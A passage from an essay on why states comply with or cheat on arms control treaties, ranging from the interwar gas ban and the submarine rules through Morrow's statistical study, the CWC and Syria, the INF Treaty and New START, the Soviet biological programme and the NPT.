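Italy and Japan, however, used gas against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. Italy had ratified the protocol, but it sprayed and bombed Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with mustard gas in 1935 and 1936. Ethiopia had no gas and hardly any aircraft. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used gas repeatedly in China from 1937, against armies with few masks and no chemical weapons. In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in kind if Japan continued. Japan kept using gas in China for a time, but it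 used almost none against American forces.

The United States had not ratified the protocol either, and did not until 1975. Yet it and Japan mostly observed the ban in the Pacific, while Italy, which had ratified, broke it in Ethiopia. This pattern fits the victims' ability to retaliate in kind much better than it fits the list of ratifications.

### Was gas just a poor weapon?

A sceptic could argue that generals held back simply because they thought gas was hardly worth the trouble. Even when the wind is right, gas does little to troops with good masks. It killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly one in a hundred of the military dead. If the sceptic is right, generals would have used little gas even without the protocol or the threat of retaliation.

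Scharre and Lamberth concede that many successful bans cover weapons of limited value, but they doubt this fully explains why so few states use gas. They think far more would if military value were the only consideration. The mere threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Iraq found gas useful against Iran in the 1980s, when Iranian troops were poorly protected and Iran could do little to retaliate.

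States may have refrained from using gas because they feared retaliation or because masks made gas less effective. These explanations are hard to separate, because states that could retaliate with gas usually also had masks. Germany's nerve agents come closest to a test. The Allies did not know about them and had no specific defence, so the agents could have been valuable against troops landing in Normandy, but Germany did not use them. This favours fear of retaliation as the explanation.

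Neither fear of retaliation nor the poor quality of gas as a weapon explains well why the United States did not use it in the last months of the Pacific war. In May 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, suggested using gas against Japanese soldiers holding out in strongpoints. Masks would not have protected them for long, and Japan had little left with which to retaliate, except against China. Reluctance among political leaders, or simply the lack of time to prepare before Japan surrendered, must have played some part.

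### How the submarine rules collapsed

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking the ship. Lifeboats counted only if the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was near. The only exceptions were for merchant ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. A separate protocol opened the rule to all states in 1936, and Germany accepted it within weeks.

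On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. German submarines were under orders to follow the rule against attacking such ships without warning, but the submarine's captain had mistaken the liner for an armed warship. Germany denied responsibility, and Britain concluded that Germany had resumed the unrestricted submarine warfare of the previous war.

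Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. On 1 October it announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines where possible. A submarine that surfaced to give warning now risked being sunk, and Germany could argue that ships with such orders had lost their protection. By the middle of October, German submarines had permission to torpedo almost any enemy merchant ship without warning. In May 1940 Britain ordered its own submarines to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. In August, Germany extended unrestricted attacks to neutral ships in a wide zone around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

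At the Nuremberg trials, Admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed in written evidence that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The tribunal cited this and the British order as reasons not to base any part of Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on breaches of the submarine rules.

The conditions that protected the gas ban were all weak at sea. The rule had exceptions, and each side could claim that the enemy's conduct had triggered one. An attack in mid-ocean left few witnesses, and a captain's mistake looked the same as a government's decision. Complying was also dangerous for a submarine, which depended on staying hidden and had no room for prisoners. Scharre and Lamberth emphasize these practical difficulties most.

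The threat of retaliation was also weak. Germany had much to gain from sinking the ships that fed Britain, but Britain had few German merchant ships to sink in return because its navy had soon driven most of them off the oceans. Morrow counts submarine warfare in both world wars as asymmetric in this way. In the Pacific, the United States had the advantage because Japan depended on imports by sea. So each act of retaliation widened the war at sea and did nothing to make the other side stop.

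A similar accident ended restraint in the air. Hitler at first ordered no attacks on British cities because he feared a reply in kind. Scharre and Lamberth recount that German bombers then hit central London by mistake at night, and Britain responded. States that rely on reciprocity have no good response to a breach that nobody ordered. If the victim lets it pass, the attacker may take that as permission, but if the victim replies, the attacker may see the reply as the first deliberate breach.

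Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have succeeded where rules about their use failed. A ban would have been clearer than those rules, but when Britain proposed one at the naval conferences of 1921–22 and 1930, France refused. It saw submarines as a cheap way to counter larger fleets.

### Morrow's evidence from a century of wars

It is easy to find one war that suggests reciprocity works and another that suggests it fails. Using statistics on many wars partly solves this problem. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) uses data on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, and the 2009 draft describes the data at length.

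Morrow and a team of researchers divided each war into pairs of enemies and judged how each side treated the other on nine subjects, including gas and germ weapons, bombing, conduct at sea, prisoners and civilians. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. The team scored how serious and frequent the violations were and combined the scores into four levels of compliance. In the 947 cases with evidence on the conduct itself, compliance was full in 41%, high in 32%, low in 21% and absent in 6%.

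Enemies tended to behave alike. In more than 90% of cases, they were no more than one level of compliance apart. But each side's conduct influences the other's, so a simple comparison exaggerates how strongly either one responds. Morrow corrected for this with an instrumental-variable method, which replaces the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction based on other factors. Morrow then estimated how likely each level of compliance was, allowing for the subject, the type of government, the balance of power and whether the two sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

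Morrow found that states responded between 28% and 162% more strongly to the enemy's conduct when both sides had ratified the treaty than in the other combinations examined. When both had ratified, a state's own compliance fell by about one level if the enemy went from full compliance to none, and full compliance was also somewhat more common. The effect of ratification did not show in the raw figures and appeared only after Morrow allowed for the other factors. Democracies that had ratified showed more restraint than those that had not, but ratification alone made little difference to how other governments behaved.

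In wars where only one side had ratified, the two sides' conduct differed most and their combined record was worst. The record looked even worse when that side was a democracy, although these cases are few and most of the differences could be due to chance. Of everything in the data, the pattern in these one-sided wars comes closest to supporting the complaint that treaties bind only honest states.

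What a rule covered affected compliance as much as reciprocity did. States complied best with the rules on gas and germ weapons and worst with those on the treatment of civilians, a difference of about one level on the compliance scale. Morrow's explanation is that a soldier cannot use gas unless commanders supply it, whereas any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. A gas attack therefore almost always reflects a decision by the army, and the victim knows whom to hold responsible. The record on gas probably overstates compliance, however, because the researchers counted a state as fully compliant if the specialist histories mention no use of gas, even if the state had never owned any.

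In areas where individual soldiers have little opportunity to break the rules, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases when both had ratified, compared with 37% when neither had. This gap is also hard to interpret, because no treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force. Every bombing case therefore counts as one where neither side had ratified, and some of the gap may come from the difference between bombs and other weapons.

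The larger difficulty is that states choose whether to ratify. Morrow thinks governments that intend to break a rule often stay out of the treaty. If so, two states that have both ratified may behave better because they were already willing to comply, rather than because ratifying changed them. The treaty would still help each government judge which enemies were likely to keep the rule. The team also recorded the date of each side's first violation where possible, but it could not list every violation, so the data do not trace the sequence of breaches and replies within a war. When both sides comply, nobody can tell whether fear held them back or they never wanted to break the rule.

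Morrow also looked for retaliation of a different kind from the original act, such as killing prisoners in reply to the bombing of a city, and found little sign that it happened regularly. This fits the Second World War, when the powers burned each other's cities and sank each other's merchant ships without warning but did not use gas on each other.

### After states gave up the means to retaliate

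The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans making and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. Its members must destroy their stocks, so they can no longer retaliate in kind. In place of that threat, the convention relies on inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and whatever punishment other states are willing to impose.

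The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Members declared stocks of more than 72,000 tonnes in total, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Egypt and North Korea have never signed the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest arsenals, still destroyed what they had declared. A state with a strong air force or nuclear weapons can punish a gas attack without using gas.

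Syria has been the hardest case. After a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed about 1,400 people, Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Inspectors verified the destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes it declared, but President Bashar al-Assad had kept part of the arsenal. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) lists a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. The United States answered each with air strikes. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

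The rebels and civilians whom Assad's forces attacked could not reply in kind, so Syria's case was closer to Ethiopia's than to wartime Germany's. American strikes took the place of retaliation by the victims, but they were brief and did not threaten Assad's hold on power. Still, the chemical attacks after 2013 were smaller. The attack on Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people and the one on Douma about 40. The loss of Syria's declared stockpile probably helped reduce their scale, which supports Russell's view that a violator has to work on a small scale. Ford's point also holds, because neither the convention nor the strikes made Assad stop.

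Inspectors learned how much Syria had hidden only after Assad fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 may have been involved, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type that had carried the sarin to Ghouta, according to the Associated Press (2026). OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July. By August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported. In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile. The work is far from finished, and Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that it is at risk because the United States has stopped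 funding it.

In Ukraine, the dispute is mainly about tear gas. The convention lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW that Russian drones often drop tear gas grenades to force soldiers out of their shelters. Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* reports that Kyiv has counted more than 12,500 incidents involving hazardous chemicals. Britain and the United States also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a more toxic choking agent. Russia says it no longer has a military chemical arsenal (The Moscow Times, 2025) and makes its own accusations against Ukraine.

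OPCW laboratories have several times confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from the battlefield. But the organisation has no standing mandate to say who is responsible for chemical attacks outside Syria, so its findings do not officially establish who used the gas. Russia has faced diplomatic consequences. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time running to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Such consequences are unlikely to deter a commander who can use a tear gas grenade to drive enemy soldiers into the open.

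Such violations could spread if other governments conclude that using gas is effective and unlikely to bring serious punishment. Egel and Vaynman (2021) observed in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Syria's attacks had not led to many other states using chemical weapons in war. But by October 2025 the OPCW's head was expressing concern about a growing number of alleged uses around the world, and the organisation is now following allegations from Sudan's civil war and from both sides in Ukraine. Most of these remain unproven. In Ukraine, inspectors have confirmed the use of tear gas, but not of the nerve or mustard agents that Syria and Iraq used. The line between legal and banned use is least clear for tear gas, because police may legally use the same grenades.

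## Catching violations before they matter: missile and biological weapons treaties

A gas attack is obvious when it happens, and the victim can then retaliate. Governments could not wait until nuclear missiles were used, so the main treaties of the later Cold War limited what each side built and owned. Each government then had to decide how much secret building by the other side it could tolerate.

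At first the United States would accept little risk of undetected violations, which kept some activities out of agreements. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections they would need to monitor them. In the 1970s American officials adopted a less demanding standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. They called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation, one large enough to endanger the other parties, in time to counter the danger.

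The Reagan administration thought this too lenient. It believed the Soviet Union would break even minor provisions, and that ignoring such breaches was politically damaging. It therefore asked for "effective verification", which would catch smaller violations too. In practice the two standards were much alike. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, told the Senate in 1988 that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" in the new missile treaty. He thought the Soviet Union could not keep a militarily useful force of banned missiles for long without the United States seeing some sign of it.

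### How soon is soon enough

The standard depends on how large a violation must be before it matters, how long detection takes, how long a response takes, and whether the injured state will respond at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 hidden missiles would upset the military balance and that a cheating state can add ten a month, so it needs 50 months. If its rival needs 24 months to build something that cancels the advantage, the rival has to detect the cheating within the first 26. With a 10% chance of detection each month, the rival has about a 94% chance of detecting it in time.

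But if the cheating state can build 50 missiles a month, it has its 500 after ten months, and the honest state can't respond in time even if it discovers the violation immediately. This rapid move from compliance to a militarily useful amount of the forbidden weapon is called breakout. Extra inspectors do little to prevent it. The honest state needs a quicker response, or a treaty that also limits the factories.

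A hidden surplus of weapons matters less when a treaty allows a large force, so the size at which a surplus becomes important varies from treaty to treaty. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed in 1985 that governments rarely agree on that size, even internally.

Monitoring also makes cheating less useful, even before anyone detects it. The Congressional Research Service points out that a government that fears discovery has to build or alter facilities to hide its work. This costs money and can leave the government less sure that its weapons will perform.

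Whether the injured state will respond is a political question. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised it in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and again in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" He argued that even excellent inspection will not deter a government that expects to discourage, get around or put up with the reaction to its cheating.

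*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's answers. Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because "memory is so short", and expected economic sanctions to restrain cautious governments more than adventurous ones. He divided military responses into restorative measures, which bring back the balance that would have existed without the treaty, and punitive measures, which go further and leave the violator worse off. Restorative measures alone deter poorly, because a state gains if its cheating goes undetected and only breaks even if it is caught.

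Yet in the repeated game described earlier, the prospect of a return to the arms race was enough to deter cheating, because both states valued the treaty and losing it was a punishment. Iklé's cheat had joined only to get ahead and would have been content with a race. Against that kind of government, the honest state has to be ready to spend more on defence and accept the risks of fiercer competition. During the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts doubted that the United States would do this, and they opposed treaties with the Soviet Union however good the monitoring was.

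### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help direct a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The Reagan administration did not believe them and declared the radar a violation.

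By the standard of the 1970s, this violation was tolerable. The building was too large to hide, and the radar was still years from working. The radar also couldn't stop missiles without interceptors, and the Soviet Union would have had to build large numbers of them in view of the same satellites. Soviet planners probably chose the site to save money, since covering the same gap legally would have meant building in the far north.

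The United States stayed in the treaty but said that it would not conclude the next big agreement, on long-range nuclear weapons, until the Soviet Union had dealt with the radar. Moscow let three members of Congress photograph the site in 1987 and halted construction. In September 1989 it agreed to take the radar down, and in October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the country had broken the treaty. Meanwhile, the two countries had signed another new treaty in 1987 and were negotiating the one on long-range weapons, which they signed in 1991.

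This is the best example of a treaty surviving a violation, but several things made it easy. The breach was visible and militarily minor, the Soviet Union wanted another agreement, and Mikhail Gorbachev had inherited the radar and had little reason to defend it. The treaty ended after the United States lawfully withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences, while Russia was complying. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that, more generally, Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them.

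### A whole class of missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

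NTI's *Treaty on the Elimination of Their Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* calls the INF Treaty the first agreement with extensive data exchange and verification, including on-site inspection. The two sides carried out 851 inspections, and each kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants. Banning the whole class of missiles also made monitoring simpler, because a single confirmed missile would prove a violation and inspectors did not have to compare a count with a limit.

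The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Some years later Russia began testing a cruise missile called the 9M729. According to American intelligence officials, Russia took advantage of an exception for test sites. It first launched the missile from a fixed launcher and flew it well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then launched the missile from a mobile launcher and flew it less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal, but together they produced a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and said the missile could not reach 500 kilometres.

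The State Department publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. American officials said that Russia had begun deploying the missile by early 2017, so the United States detected the violation before Russia deployed the missile. The response was much slower. Washington spent years raising the matter with Moscow and did not announce plans that included research on a missile of its own until 2017. NATO endorsed the American finding in December 2018, the United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The Federation of American Scientists noted that, 16 days later, the United States tested a missile that would have broken the treaty.

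The violation's military significance is debatable. American estimates in early 2019 put the number of 9M729 missiles at under a hundred, and Russia could already reach the same targets with legal missiles on ships and aircraft. General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, told senators in 2017 that the missiles as deployed gave Russia no advantage in Europe. A witness at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing argued for staying in the treaty because violations are easier to expose and reverse from inside it. But by staying, the United States would have had to keep observing a total ban that Russia was breaking with few consequences.

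Both governments also had reasons to dislike the treaty that were unrelated to cheating. It barred Russia and the United States from having missiles that other countries, above all China, had built. China was a holdout, but the treaty had not been designed with it in mind. Perkovich suggests that a party disadvantaged by a change in the balance becomes interested in cheating or leaving, and that Russia may have seen this treaty that way. Anderson and Nelson (2019) call the treaty "wildly successful in its time" but unable to adapt.

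For about 25 years, neither country had a significant land-based force of these missiles. Since the treaty ended, both have moved towards rebuilding one. The United States sent a land-based launcher for them to the Philippines in 2024. Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro that November, and in August 2025 it dropped its declared moratorium on deploying such weapons.

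### New START without inspectors

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In the first 11 months, American teams made 16 inspections in Russia, Russian teams made 17 in the United States, and the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications.

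The United States and Russia paused inspections under their nuclear arms control treaty in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, in protest at American policy over the war in Ukraine (NBC News, *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty*). Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, and the next month a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia promised to stay within the treaty's main limits, and the United States took countermeasures.

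Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile. This limited what the State Department could conclude in its January 2025 report to Congress. It had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but could not certify that Russia had complied. It thought Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, according to Newsmax's *State Dept: Russia May Have Exceeded Warhead Limits* (2025). Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* lists what the United States had lost: inspections, notices of changes, and twice-yearly declarations of deployed warheads. Without them, the United States could still rule out a violation large enough to matter soon, but not a small one. Its confidence also rested partly on years of earlier inspections, whose findings become outdated as Russia replaces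 its missiles.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits if the United States did the same, and Russian officials repeated the offer on 11 February. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump wrote that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, denied knowing of any agreement to keep the limits, according to *State Department Official: No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*.

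China has been one obstacle to replacing New START. It rejects joint reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but Yeaw indicated that the administration might put talks with several countries first, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

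SIPRI expected in June 2026 that Russia and the United States would both deploy more warheads, Russia mainly through new missiles that carry more warheads each, and the United States by loading more onto existing launchers or bringing empty launchers back into use. With no inspections or data exchanges, neither can count the other's deployed warheads with much confidence. Congress has also lost a source of warning. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* points out that the government had to tell the Senate of any sign of a planned Russian breakout only while the treaty was in force.

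### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence for the objection to arms control. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

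Britain, which proposed the ban on biological weapons, thought nobody could verify it with the technology of the time. The United States did not insist on verification because it had already decided in 1969 to give up its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the mid-1970s that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced some 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of receiving the order.

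The first strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected the truth and asked for an explanation, but could not prove its case, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible for years. Britain and the United States learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The two governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop.

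By the standard for missile treaties, the convention failed completely. The violation was vast, and the decisive evidence came from one defector more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. The response was weak too. Roberts describes a process that Britain, the United States and Russia set up to bring Russia into full compliance. It stalled in the mid-1990s without foreign experts having entered the main military laboratories. Since 2021 the State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

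An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) points out that a government will neglect other ways of reducing a threat if it wrongly believes a treaty has reduced it, and that a rival has more reason to cheat if it knows nobody can detect cheating. This history closely fits Ford's complaint that unverified bans restrain only scrupulous states.

The convention did less harm to the United States than this suggests, though, because the United States had given up biological weapons before the treaty. Without the convention, it would probably still have had none, and the Soviet Union would probably still have had a programme. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, so it could have answered a biological attack with something worse. In the earlier model's terms, the payoff to the only state that held back was not disastrous. The greater harm may have been to defences. The convention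 allows vaccines and protective research, but a government that doubts the threat will pay for less of them.

The convention also gave London and Washington a legal ground for their demands in 1990, since no other rule barred the Soviet Union from having the weapons. But the demands came late, and Gorbachev met them with denials and partial concessions. It is hard to find evidence that the convention made the Soviet programme smaller, though disguising the programme did take resources.

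The lack of inspections may also have encouraged Soviet cheating by leaving suspicions about the Americans unchecked. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found that they were no longer in use. A similar tour in 1975 would have removed one argument for the Soviet programme, though it probably would not have stopped it, because the programme had so much momentum and supported so many jobs.

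### Would inspections have caught it?

From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol to add some verification. The 2001 draft would have required declarations from certain laboratories and factories and visits to some of them, and would have allowed investigations of suspicious sites if the members' executive council approved. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. The second objection is the trade-off between transparency and security described earlier.

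Two episodes from the 1990s show what inspectors can find. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, knowing what to look for thanks to Pasechnik. Their hosts had cleaned up and gave evasive answers, but the visitors still saw equipment and research that made little sense for civilian work. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and that about 17 tonnes were missing. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents.

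So biological cheating can leave traces, despite the common claim that a ban can't be verified. But the experts in Russia had a defector's help, and the inspectors in Iraq had powers that the Security Council imposed after Iraq lost a war. The protocol would have given its inspectors much less power. American officials were probably right that it would have missed a careful cheat, but they did not show that the convention was better off without it. Even weak inspections would have forced a cheat to hide more people and buildings.

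### Fewer new treaties with inspections

Like the biological convention, many arms control agreements have no inspections. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, taken from a database at Uppsala University, by the strongest oversight each provides. Agreements with the most oversight let inspectors confirm what states report. Next are those in which states only report on themselves, then those that provide only for consultation. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight of any kind.

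Wan and colleagues also found that states concluded 17 new agreements with inspections in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. They attribute the 1990s agreements to a rare combination of trust and shared vulnerability, and think that opportunity has passed.

The figures come from a two-day research event and should be read with some caution. They give a minor regional accord the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspections also continued under the treaties of the 1990s during the decade that produced no new inspected treaties. Wan and colleagues did not test whether states cheat more on agreements that have no oversight.

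Oversight can also be absent for opposite reasons. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited long-range warheads and had no verification provisions of its own. The United States thought that it did not need inspections. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that neither side had any interest in evading the treaty, since it only put into writing the cuts that both had already announced. The year before, the United States had turned down the biological protocol because it thought that inspections would not work. Both decisions help to explain the zero for the 2000s.

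Trust is also a doubtful explanation, because the two governments had little trust in each other when they signed the 1987 missile treaty. Egel and Vaynman argue that states instead need to believe that the other side also benefits. They add that the Soviet leadership changed its mind during the 1980s about how much secrecy it needed.

### Can cooperation survive cheating?

Egel and Vaynman also argue that a government need not settle past violations before it signs a new agreement, contrary to the common view. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the missile treaty and START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, while Soviet violations were still unresolved, including the radar near Krasnoyarsk and breaches of SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range weapons. They think a government should respond to cheating proportionately, and in most cases should not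 reject further cooperation.

Their evidence is mixed. They write that neither set of violations brought down the agreement concerned. That is true of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty but not of SALT II, whose limits the United States had been observing even though the Senate never ratified it. In 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop, giving Soviet violations as a main reason, and that November it exceeded one of the limits. Yet the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty a year later, so the broader claim stands, because the cheating that helped to end one agreement did not prevent the next. Similarly, the United States and Russia extended New START for five years in 2021, only 18 months after the INF Treaty had ended over a Russian violation.

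The biological programme also fits their claim, but less well. When George Bush signed START with Gorbachev in July 1991, he knew from Pasechnik that the Soviet Union had been breaking the biological convention on a huge scale. He and the British government had kept this quiet, partly to protect Gorbachev and the other negotiations. Cooperation on nuclear weapons survived because they did not press the biological violation as hard as they could have, and the Soviet biological weapons work continued while they held back.

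A treaty can also be worth keeping for the information it provides, even if one party violates it. Egel and Vaynman's example is the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States had complained about Russian compliance since at least 2010, but in 2014 it still used information from the flights in dealing with Russia's actions in Ukraine. It could also show the pictures to allies without exposing its own intelligence sources. The United States lost access to the flights when it left the treaty in 2020.

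For more than four years after first publicly accusing Russia of violating the treaty with the 9M729 missile, the United States kept to the treaty and pressed Russia to return to compliance, both in private and in the commission the treaty had created for such disputes. A similar approach had worked with the radar because Moscow was willing to give it up to get the next agreement. This time Russia valued the missile more than the treaty, and kept deploying it both before and after the United States withdrew.

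## Slowing the spread to more states: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Cold War missile treaties bound two states that could each watch the other and match what it built. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, covers almost the whole world and treats its members unequally. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons, while every other member promises never to acquire them. In return, the others get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline. *THE NPT AT 50* (Kutchesfahani, 2018) recalls that an Argentine ambassador called this arrangement "the disarmament of the disarmed".

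Four other states now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. So the NPT binds neither the states that had the weapons first nor the four that got them later. Its supporters claim only that more states would have nuclear weapons without the treaty.

### How an unequal treaty could slow the spread

Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Inspectors count the material, seal it, film it and return to check it. They aim to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which is 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. They try to do so within about a month if the material could go almost straight into a weapon, but allow up to a year if it would first need enriching. A government that wants a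 bomb must either take material that inspectors are monitoring or build a second, hidden set of plants, which is slower and costs more.

Members may not export nuclear material or specialised equipment unless the IAEA can inspect how the buyer uses it. India showed why this rule matters in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. But the treaty also promises its members civilian technology, some of which is useful for making weapons. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, describes a statistical study in which Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were slightly less likely to pursue weapons, but that the spread of technology offset this effect.

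The treaty can also make it safer for a state to forgo nuclear weapons if its neighbours do too. Switzerland, which had studied building a bomb, signed in 1969 but said it would wait for other countries before ratifying. It ratified in 1977, after 99 states had done so. Kutchesfahani attributes this to a growing norm against nuclear weapons. Switzerland's behaviour also looks like the stag hunt described earlier, in which a state gives up a weapon once it expects others to do the same.

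States next to a holdout lack that reassurance. Pakistan said it would join if India did, and neither has. But Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981, although Israel already had nuclear weapons, so a holdout does not always stop its neighbours from joining.

A member that wants to leave the treaty must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain why. Other governments will assume that a member that expels inspectors wants a bomb, whereas they learn little when a state that never joined refuses them. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how this could trap a government that regrets its predecessor's decision to join but fears that leaving might bring sanctions or an attack.

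### Nine armed states instead of twenty-five

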